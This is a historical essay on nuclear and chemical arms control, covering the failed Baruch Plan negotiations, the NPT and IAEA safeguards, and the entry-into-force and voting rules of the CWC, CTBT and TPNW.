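Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*. States would promise never to use atomic weapons and would forbid making or keeping them. Zaidi and Dafoe write that states would destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force, but the Australian Delegation, United Nations, reported in a cable that the three months ran from signature. Each state would pass laws with severe penalties for violations within six months, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of information and compliance, and the veto would remain.

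Gromyko defended national penalties as a matter of sovereignty. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of bans that had failed. Thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial warfare, he said, yet all the major states went on researching both. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that when delegates pressed Gromyko to explain his plan, he said the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

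Under Baruch's plan, the two sides would have made very unequal sacrifices. Only the United States had bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union would have given up a programme it was keeping secret, and nobody would have been able to check that it had.

### Who would give up what, and when

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed over the order of the steps towards it. The table follows the American proposals. The consultants insisted only that raw materials come first and left the rest of the schedule to negotiation, while Baruch proposed that bomb-making stop only after the system was running.

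| Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks in the Commission | Some theoretical information | Nothing |
| States ratify the treaty and create the Authority | More information, as the Authority needs it | Its legal freedom to build a bomb |
| The Authority surveys and takes control of raw materials | Control of its ore, and what it knows about mining and refining | Control of its ore, and secrecy about where the ore and the related sites are |
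| The Authority takes over dangerous plants and builds others abroad | Hanford and Oak Ridge | Any plants it has built |
| The system is fully working | Bomb-making, its bombs and its knowledge of weapon design | Nothing further |

If the arrangement had collapsed after the third step, the United States would have learned where Soviet uranium was and would still have had its bombs and plants. The consultants offered this to American readers as a reassurance, writing that in a breakdown at any time during the transition "we shall be in a favorable position with ..." (text at Atomic Archive). Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have abandoned the process partway and lost little.

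Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same point in 1946. He thought the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked in its first detailed attack why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

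Splitting the exchange into small equal slices would have been hard because the two sides were trading different things. A government can destroy bombs one at a time and stop if the other side cheats, but it cannot take back the location of a mine once it has revealed it. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a looser scheme in which a later stage could begin before an earlier one ended. But Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, which upset Truman, and he had to restore them. The General Assembly then told the Commission to work in separate stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began. In his December 1946 text, Baruch wanted the Commission itself to decide when a stage was complete. The Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted there, so it would have had no way to ensure that the last stage was reached.

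### The vote of December 1946

Late in the year Baruch pressed for an immediate vote, but most of the twelve members opposed him. He then made his first concession after months of inflexible diplomacy, according to TIME's *Atomic Age*. On 20 December the Commission approved the plan in principle by 10 votes to none, with Poland abstaining and Gromyko withdrawing from the discussion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission; Churchill Hits Burma Freedom* (1946). A working committee then adjusted the wording, under a Canadian compromise, to fit a disarmament resolution the General Assembly had just passed.

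Later accounts disagree about where and when the final vote took place. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, and the US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *International Control*, dates it to 31 December. According to records from the time, the Commission voted on 30 December. That evening the Australian delegation cabled home that the Commission had approved the report that day by 10 votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946). The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) has the same date. The later date probably comes from the covering letter to the Council, which the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Letter from the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1947) lists under 31 December.

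The two abstentions did not block the plan in the Commission. A single Soviet vote could stop the plan only in the Security Council, where the report went next. TIME observed that week that the next two stages would require unanimity.

In March 1947 the Security Council asked for another report, and the Soviet Union circulated amendments to the first one. By then, according to OSTI, the plan had effectively failed. The Council's *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948) merely passed the Commission's three reports to the General Assembly. The Assembly endorsed the majority's plan on 4 November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, according to a US chronology published by the advocacy group ICAAD, but it could not force the Soviet Union to accept it. Truman announced the first Soviet atomic explosion on 23 September 1949. A month later a committee of six states reported that the two sides still differed fundamentally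 over sovereignty.

### Did the veto kill the plan?

On 30 December, Gromyko objected that the control system was not clearly within the Security Council and that the proposals on the veto amounted to revising the Charter. He also wanted a decision to ban atomic weapons to come first. Moscow had insisted on a broad veto at San Francisco only the year before, so Baruch's attack on the veto may seem to explain why the plan failed.

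Several prominent Americans thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Wallace, who all held that the veto would make no difference in a crisis. Suppose a great power seizes the Authority's plants on its territory and starts to make bombs. Without a veto, the Council can order punishment, but the only punishment likely to stop such a state is war, and every other government will decide for itself whether to fight. Those governments face the same decision if the violator can veto the order. Once states had ratified the treaty, Wallace wrote, "the question of veto becomes meaningless", because after a violation the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war.

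This argument is convincing about war with a great power but less so about the Authority's ordinary work. The Authority would constantly have had to decide whether to license a reactor or send a survey team to a remote province, and a veto over those decisions could have paralysed it. The Commission's final report recommended keeping the veto out of the Authority's work. But Baruch had promoted the plan to the American public by emphasising punishment, where the voting rule mattered least, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that this left him little room to compromise. A veto would also have mattered if the violator were a small country protected by a permanent member, since the Council can coerce a small country without a world war.

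The veto was valuable to Moscow because the United States and its friends had a comfortable majority in UN bodies, as the votes of 10 to none showed. Without a veto, that majority could have given UN approval to a war against the Soviet Union. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control organisation to be American in practice.

Dropping Baruch's clause abolishing the veto would have left most of the dispute in place. Foreign surveyors would still have entered the Soviet Union early, and the American bombs would still have gone last. Washington would still have been unwilling to destroy its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet factories. The clause made agreement harder, but it looks more like one obstacle among several than the cause of the failure.

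The Soviet Union could stop the plan without a veto by refusing to sign or ratify the treaty. Under Baruch's December text, the control system would enter into force only when the states whose participation was necessary for its success had done both, and the Soviet Union was clearly one of them. The United States could also refuse, because Baruch's offer was subject to American constitutional procedures, including the Senate's consent.

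### Inspection and the fear of attack

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan failed for several separate reasons and would have failed even without some of them. One reason was a conflict between transparency and security, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed into a general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspection has to be thorough enough to convince one side that the other is not secretly arming, but thorough inspection also gives the first side the information it would need to attack. If one government needs more inspection as proof than the other can safely allow, no agreement satisfies both.

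In 1946, American war planners knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great difficulty choosing targets there. An inspection that surveyed Soviet uranium deposits and nuclear sites would have helped them. Generals including Curtis LeMay argued for using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Lighter inspection would not have reassured Washington, whose intelligence services mostly failed to foresee the 1949 Soviet test.

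The consultants had tried to avoid this conflict by replacing most inspection with ownership, and they expected to need systematic inspection only for raw materials. But the Authority would still have needed a permanent right to enter any region and survey it again, which was the access that worried Moscow. The negotiators of 1946 did not have the satellites, seismic instruments and air sampling that later allowed states to monitor one another from outside. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that these tools eased the problem.

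The plan also had little support in Washington. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required substantial American concessions, and Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, usually said twenty years, although two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four. Secrecy made the advantage look larger than it was. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

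### What Stalin wanted

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables from Stalin's personal archive to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely and adjusted their position. On 12 October 1946 Skobeltsyn urged Molotov to take a more active line, because the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later.

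This could be a sign of real movement, but Holloway warns against assuming that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counterproposal could help with that even if no one accepted it. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's recollection is not proof, but it is consistent with Stalin's bomb programme. Placing the inspectors under the Security Council would also have kept a Soviet veto over their findings.

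### The case that a deal was possible

Oppenheimer thought the Soviet refusal was an essential part of why the plan failed, but not the only reason. Summerscales recounts that Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and blamed Washington for working through UN committees instead of approaching the Soviet leadership directly. The Soviets had shown cautious interest in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report before Baruch changed it. TIME thought the American plan was sound, but wrote that Baruch seemed to regard the slightest suggested change as an outrage.

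The best evidence in this case is the timing of the vote. In November Stalin accepted inspection in principle. On 14 December the Soviet Union joined a unanimous resolution on disarmament that used most of Molotov's wording. Baruch got the vote he wanted sixteen days later, before anyone had established how much inspection Stalin would tolerate. A more patient American delegate could have offered to drop the veto clause and set a date for ending bomb production in return for early access to Soviet sites. Nobody made that offer, so the archives cannot show how Stalin would have responded.

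A weaker treaty might have been possible. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, had proposed a covenant under which the Soviet Union would refrain from developing a bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use its own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe fault the proposal for having no safeguards or punishments, so it would have depended on trusting a government that had already started a secret programme. An authority with the right to own Soviet mines and run Soviet plants was much harder to achieve. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have required very different circumstances, such as equal American and Soviet arsenals, or Stalin's death in late 1945 and more accommodating successors. They acknowledge that this is a single case and that historians know far more about its American side.

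## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

After a 1946 plan for an authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear plants failed, governments settled for something weaker. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology, which was established in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 1970 its inspectors have also checked compliance with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which almost every country has ratified. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

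### An agency without a veto

The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. No single power could block it, whereas any of the five permanent Security Council members could have blocked the UN Charter. The great powers could accept this because the agency had little authority over anyone. It could apply safeguards (accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use) only to projects it assisted or that states asked it to cover. The first rules, in 1961, applied only to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. Later rules extended to power stations and fuel plants, but inspections still covered only particular reactors or batches of fuel, usually because the exporter had insisted. A government could build a second reactor without outside help and keep inspectors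 out of it.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. All the agency's members, which numbered 178 by 2024, elect the other 22 for two-year terms. Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, including whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement.

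The Board can withdraw the agency's technical help from an offender, but it must report the state to the Security Council for anything stronger. Stronger enforcement therefore moves from a body that votes by majority to one where five states have a veto.

### The bargain of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT together and presented identical drafts in Geneva in August 1967. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that such a treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. Because the treaty's main restrictions fell on other countries, it avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan. Neither superpower had to disarm first or let the other's surveyors in.

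The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help others obtain the bomb. All other parties promise never to make or acquire one, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. These country-wide safeguards were a large step up from the older system. In return, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and asks suppliers to share the technology. It also commits every party, including the five, to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith, but the disarmament article sets no deadline and provides for no inspections.

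The NPT could enter into force once it had been ratified by Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which kept the official copies of the treaty, and by 40 other states. This happened in March 1970, less than two years after the treaty opened for signature. France and China stayed out until 1992, but their absence did little damage because the treaty would have let them keep their weapons. The states whose membership mattered most were those that could build a bomb but had not yet done so. No particular one of them had to ratify before the treaty took effect, so none could hold it up for everyone else.

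The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) explains that this figure includes North Korea, whose withdrawal remains legally contested, and that Palestine was the last to join, in 2015. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined, and neither has South Sudan, which became independent in 2011.

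A country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 can join as a nuclear-weapon state only if an amendment moves that cut-off date. An amendment needs approval from a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA Board, and it binds only the parties that ratify it. Without an amendment, a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty must give up its weapons to join. South Africa is the only state to have done this with weapons it had built itself. It dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991.

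### What moved the reluctant states

Joining was easy for most governments because they had no prospect of building a bomb, and the treaty offered them technical help and some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. Even a country that could build a bomb might prefer a region without nuclear weapons to one where its rivals had them too. The countries that hesitated were mostly industrialised states that relied on American protection or had a rival outside the treaty.

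West Germany worried Moscow most. West German critics of the treaty feared permanent second-class status, and the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss compared the treaty to Versailles. German industry feared that inspectors would carry its secrets to competitors. To address industry's concern, a compromise let Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, keep doing much of the accounting while the IAEA verified its results. American troops and the NATO guarantee made a German bomb less necessary. Willy Brandt's new government, which wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, signed in November 1969, but ratification took until May 1975. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy puts more weight on threats than on reassurance. He argues that Washington made clear that West Germany could lose American protection if it did not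 give up the nuclear option.

South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it. After the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, made ratification a condition of the sale, and Seoul ratified in April 1975. But ratification alone did not end Park's interest in a bomb. He did not drop the French plant until early 1976, after American officials warned that buying it would endanger the whole security relationship.

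Ukraine joined the treaty in 1994 and gave up about 1,900 strategic warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its soil, although it never had full control over their use. In return it received reactor fuel, American money, and assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. None of the three promised to defend it, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, as any government weighing a similar offer today knows.

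After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-built research reactor, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their terms of sale. From 1992 the group required most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, which gave countries outside the treaty a practical reason to join. In 2008, however, the group exempted India at American urging, so India could buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. The exemption weakened one of the stronger incentives for membership.

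### Iraq and the undeclared plants

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s. During those years Iraq was also building equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it at the same research complex the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors normally checked only the material and buildings that a government had declared. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had little information on which to base a request and almost never made one.

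The 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which made inspection and the removal of bomb-making capacity a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors could go anywhere, take documents and destroy equipment. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team trying to stop lorries from carrying enrichment machines away from a military site. By the late 1990s the agency had dismantled the programme. Iraq had accepted the inspectors' powers only after losing a war, at a rare moment when none of the Security Council's five permanent members would protect it.

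The IAEA could not give itself the same powers in other countries. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples that can reveal secret enrichment. But each state chooses whether to accept a protocol, so the states that most need closer inspection can refuse it without breaking the NPT. More than 140 states have brought one into force, while Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria have not. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times as its dispute with Western governments worsened.

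### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, under Soviet pressure, but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. Inspectors soon found that samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

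Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but nobody has the power to reject its reasons. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA Board voted 28 to 2, with China against, to report North Korea to the Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and let the inspectors in. China abstained on that text and had made clear that it opposed sanctions.

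A day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it during talks with the United States. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. When that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty immediately, arguing that only one day of the old notice period remained. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again the following month, with no votes against, and the Council again did not impose sanctions. North Korea is still the only country to have formally withdrawn, according to the NESA Center's *Iran and the Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2025).

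The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test, when even China voted for them. By then it was too late to prevent the bomb, and sanctions could only punish North Korea for building it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported on violations of the sanctions. The other parties to the NPT have never formally decided whether North Korea left the treaty, partly because either ruling would cause trouble. If North Korea is still a member, it is violating the treaty every day, and if it is not, a state can join, use its membership to build up a nuclear industry, and then leave lawfully.

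### Iran inside the treaty

Iran was one of the treaty's original parties. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear facilities, and inspections then found violations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. This time the permanent members agreed, and the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it did not. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and Iran later began to exceed the limits.

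The 2015 agreement with Iran included an unusual way to keep a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, a participant could complain of serious non-performance, and the Security Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically. A single permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. CFJC Today's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions ahead of deadline* describes the process as designed to be veto-proof.

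Britain, France and Germany triggered the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. A Security Council draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed with four votes out of fifteen, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A second attempt a week later failed by the same margin, and the sanctions took effect again on 28 September.

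Russia and China, however, refused to accept that the mechanism had worked. In September 2026 they vetoed the panel of experts on Iran, which eleven of the Council's fifteen members had supported. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia told the Council Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and the meeting had no legal basis. A legal device that restores a rule over a great power's objection cannot make that power enforce the rule or help to monitor it.

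By then two wars had disrupted the inspections. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. A memorandum signed in June was supposed to lead to a final agreement within 60 days, but the period ended in August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

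Iran has since let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not the bombed ones, and has not provided updated reports on its nuclear material. Before the June 2025 attacks it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons. The agency can no longer verify where that material is. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) lists Russia, China and Niger as the opponents, and predicts no Council action because Russia and China can veto it. Iran's ambassador said that the attacks had made safe access materially impossible, and Iran's president offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

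The Council met on the referral in late October over Russian and Chinese objections, according to *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Both governments had supported action in 2006. The Board's procedure was the same in 2006 and 2026, but the permanent members no longer agreed on what to do with its findings.

Iran could respond by leaving the NPT. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, the Iranian parliament took up a withdrawal bill in March 2026, and a spokesman for the responsible committee said the treaty had brought the country no benefit. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that can veto legislation, would also have to approve any bill. In September the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the decision would depend on American behaviour.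 By 23 November several bills were ready and awaiting the leadership's decision, a parliamentary committee chairman told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The same day, the foreign ministry's spokesman said Iran had not decided to leave and remained bound by the treaty, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Vesti.az.

If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, its membership and its duty to accept full safeguards would both end three months later. Staying in has some value for Iran, since leaving would look like an announcement that it wanted a bomb and might provoke another attack. But Iran can also point out that two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed a member's inspected facilities. Whatever the merits of the Western case about Iran's conduct, those attacks make membership less attractive.

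### One majority decision, then consensus

After Italy, West Germany and others objected to a permanent commitment, the drafters of the NPT gave it an initial term of 25 years. A conference would then be held at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The parties had accepted this rule when they ratified, so the decision would bind all of them without a second round of ratifications, and a state that disagreed could only withdraw.

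At the 1995 conference in New York, Canada gathered more than a hundred co-sponsors for extending the treaty indefinitely, well over half of the parties. Since the result was certain, the president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, had the conference adopt the extension without a vote. Governments with doubts received a programme of disarmament goals, stronger five-yearly reviews, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. None of these had the legal force of the extension. The states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, which had been their best bargaining tool.

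Review conferences decide by consensus, and they last agreed on a substantive final document in 2010 (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

The 2026 conference also failed, after four weeks of talks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that he would not put his final draft forward. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the deadlock mainly to a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural agreement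 on improving later reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031.

The failure shows how little influence the reviews have over the five nuclear-weapon states, although it does not change anyone's legal duties, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, so even a successful conference would have committed them to little. Large cuts to nuclear arsenals since the Cold War came mainly from decisions and treaties made by Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. Frustrated non-nuclear states have written a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed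 state has joined it.

### Did the treaty slow the spread?

Comparing members with non-members can overstate the NPT's effect, because governments chose whether to join. India, Israel and Pakistan, three of the four states that never joined, have the bomb, while North Korea is the only state to have joined as a non-nuclear state and then built one. But those three stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of a bomb, and many members would never have built one even without the treaty.

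*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, statistically adjusted for differences between states that ratified the treaty and states that did not, and still found that membership made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Such adjustments depend on measuring how much each government wanted a bomb before it joined, which governments have good reason to hide. The result is good evidence that the treaty had some effect, but it cannot provide a reliable estimate of how many bombs the treaty prevented.

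Other scholars credit the limited spread of nuclear weapons mainly to the power of strong states. Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) describes how the United States used alliances, arms sales, sanctions and threats of force to stop other countries from getting the bomb, with the treaty as one instrument among many. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that American sanctions look ineffective because they mostly hit countries that did not depend on the United States and had already decided to endure them. The threat of sanctions deterred dependent countries, which rarely started weapons programmes after Washington wrote such penalties into law in the 1970s. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) describes the NPT as an arrangement between the superpowers to keep the bomb from everyone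 else, including their own allies.

The South Korean case supports the view that power mattered most. Park ratified because Canada, a supplier, demanded it, and gave up the French plant because the United States, his protector, threatened him. Yet the treaty gave Canada a clear, lawful condition to set, which other countries had already accepted. It also gave South Korea an obligation that inspectors could check. Without the treaty, Washington and Ottawa would have had to negotiate with each country separately and persuade it that its neighbours were accepting the same terms. The inspections also made cheating slower and riskier, even though Iraq evaded them for years.

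The treaty probably made the most difference to countries that could have built a bomb but were undecided, and whose restraint depended on what their neighbours did. It made much less difference to governments determined to have one. Pressure from a powerful protector or a united Security Council could sometimes stop those governments, but the treaty could not create either kind of pressure.

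## Three weapons treaties and their conditions for entry into force

The drafters of a treaty have to decide whose ratifications it needs before it binds anyone. The NPT needed three named states and any 40 others. Three other weapons treaties set different conditions. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) needed ratification by any 65 states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) needs 44 particular states, and after thirty years nine of them have still not ratified it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) needed any 50 states, and it took effect without ratification by any country that has nuclear weapons.

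| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications required | Entry into force | States that have ratified | Important states missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | January 1993 | Any 65 | April 1997 | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |
| CTBT | September 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force | 179 | China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, United States |
| TPNW | September 2017 | Any 50 | January 2021 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

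### Sixty-five ratifications and a deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva for negotiating weapons treaties, finished the text in 1992. The treaty was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than January 1995.

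The United States and Russia held nearly all the world's declared chemical weapons, so the drafters accepted a real risk that the treaty would take effect without the two countries that mattered most. This nearly happened, because neither the United States nor Russia had ratified by 31 October 1996, when Hungary supplied the 65th ratification and so fixed the starting date at 29 April 1997.

However, states that stayed out would lose trade and influence. From the day the treaty took effect, members could not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. After three years the ban would extend to a second list, which includes chemicals used in inks, flame retardants and medicines. The ozone treaty had already used trade measures against non-members. Only members could sit on the new organisation's Executive Council or supply its inspectors, so states that joined late would miss the months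 when the others settled the working rules.

American chemical companies had helped design the inspection system and wanted the United States to join. Their trade association warned that exclusion could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. Their lobbying was unusual because the treaty would send foreign inspectors into their own plants.

President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, opposed it. The administration abandoned a vote planned for September 1996 after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against the treaty. Hungary ratified seven weeks later, which meant the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 even if the United States had not joined. The Senate consented on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and the United States ratified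 the next day.

The deadline was only part of the reason the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clinton accepted 28 conditions and agreed to a reorganisation of the foreign-policy agencies that Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted. Bob Dole dropped his opposition the day before the vote. Congress had also ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, so the treaty required little that the country was not already doing. But a committee chairman can block a treaty most effectively by doing nothing, and the fixed date meant that delay would cost money to companies that senators listened to.

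Opponents proposed five further conditions, which the Senate struck out. One would have stopped the President from ratifying until Russia had done so. Another would have made him wait for a list of states to join, including China, Iran, Libya and North Korea, so Libya could have kept the United States out of the treaty by not joining. Russia ratified in November 1997. American membership probably made that easier, although nobody can show that it was decisive.

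### Outvoting Russia at The Hague

The convention's members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, and none of them has a veto. They elect its Executive Council, which decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all 41 members. All the convention's members also meet in an annual conference, where they first seek consensus. If they cannot reach it, they wait 24 hours and can then decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

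Members seldom used this power against a major state until 2018. The organisation's investigators could establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. A joint team with the United Nations had been naming culprits since 2015, but in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain then led a call for a special session of the OPCW conference.

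On 27 June 2018 the session voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, restoring a function that a Russian veto in the Security Council had ended. Russia argued that only the Council could assign blame. It opposed the change again in November, when the budget came up, and lost by 99 votes to 27.

In 2020 the new team found the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in 2017. The conference responded in April 2021 by suspending some of Syria's rights, as Wasil and colleagues mention. The decision, which removed Syria's right to vote, passed by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. In November 2023 the conference recommended, by 69 to 10, that members tighten controls on exports to Syria that could help it make chemical weapons. The same week Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council, where it had always had a seat.

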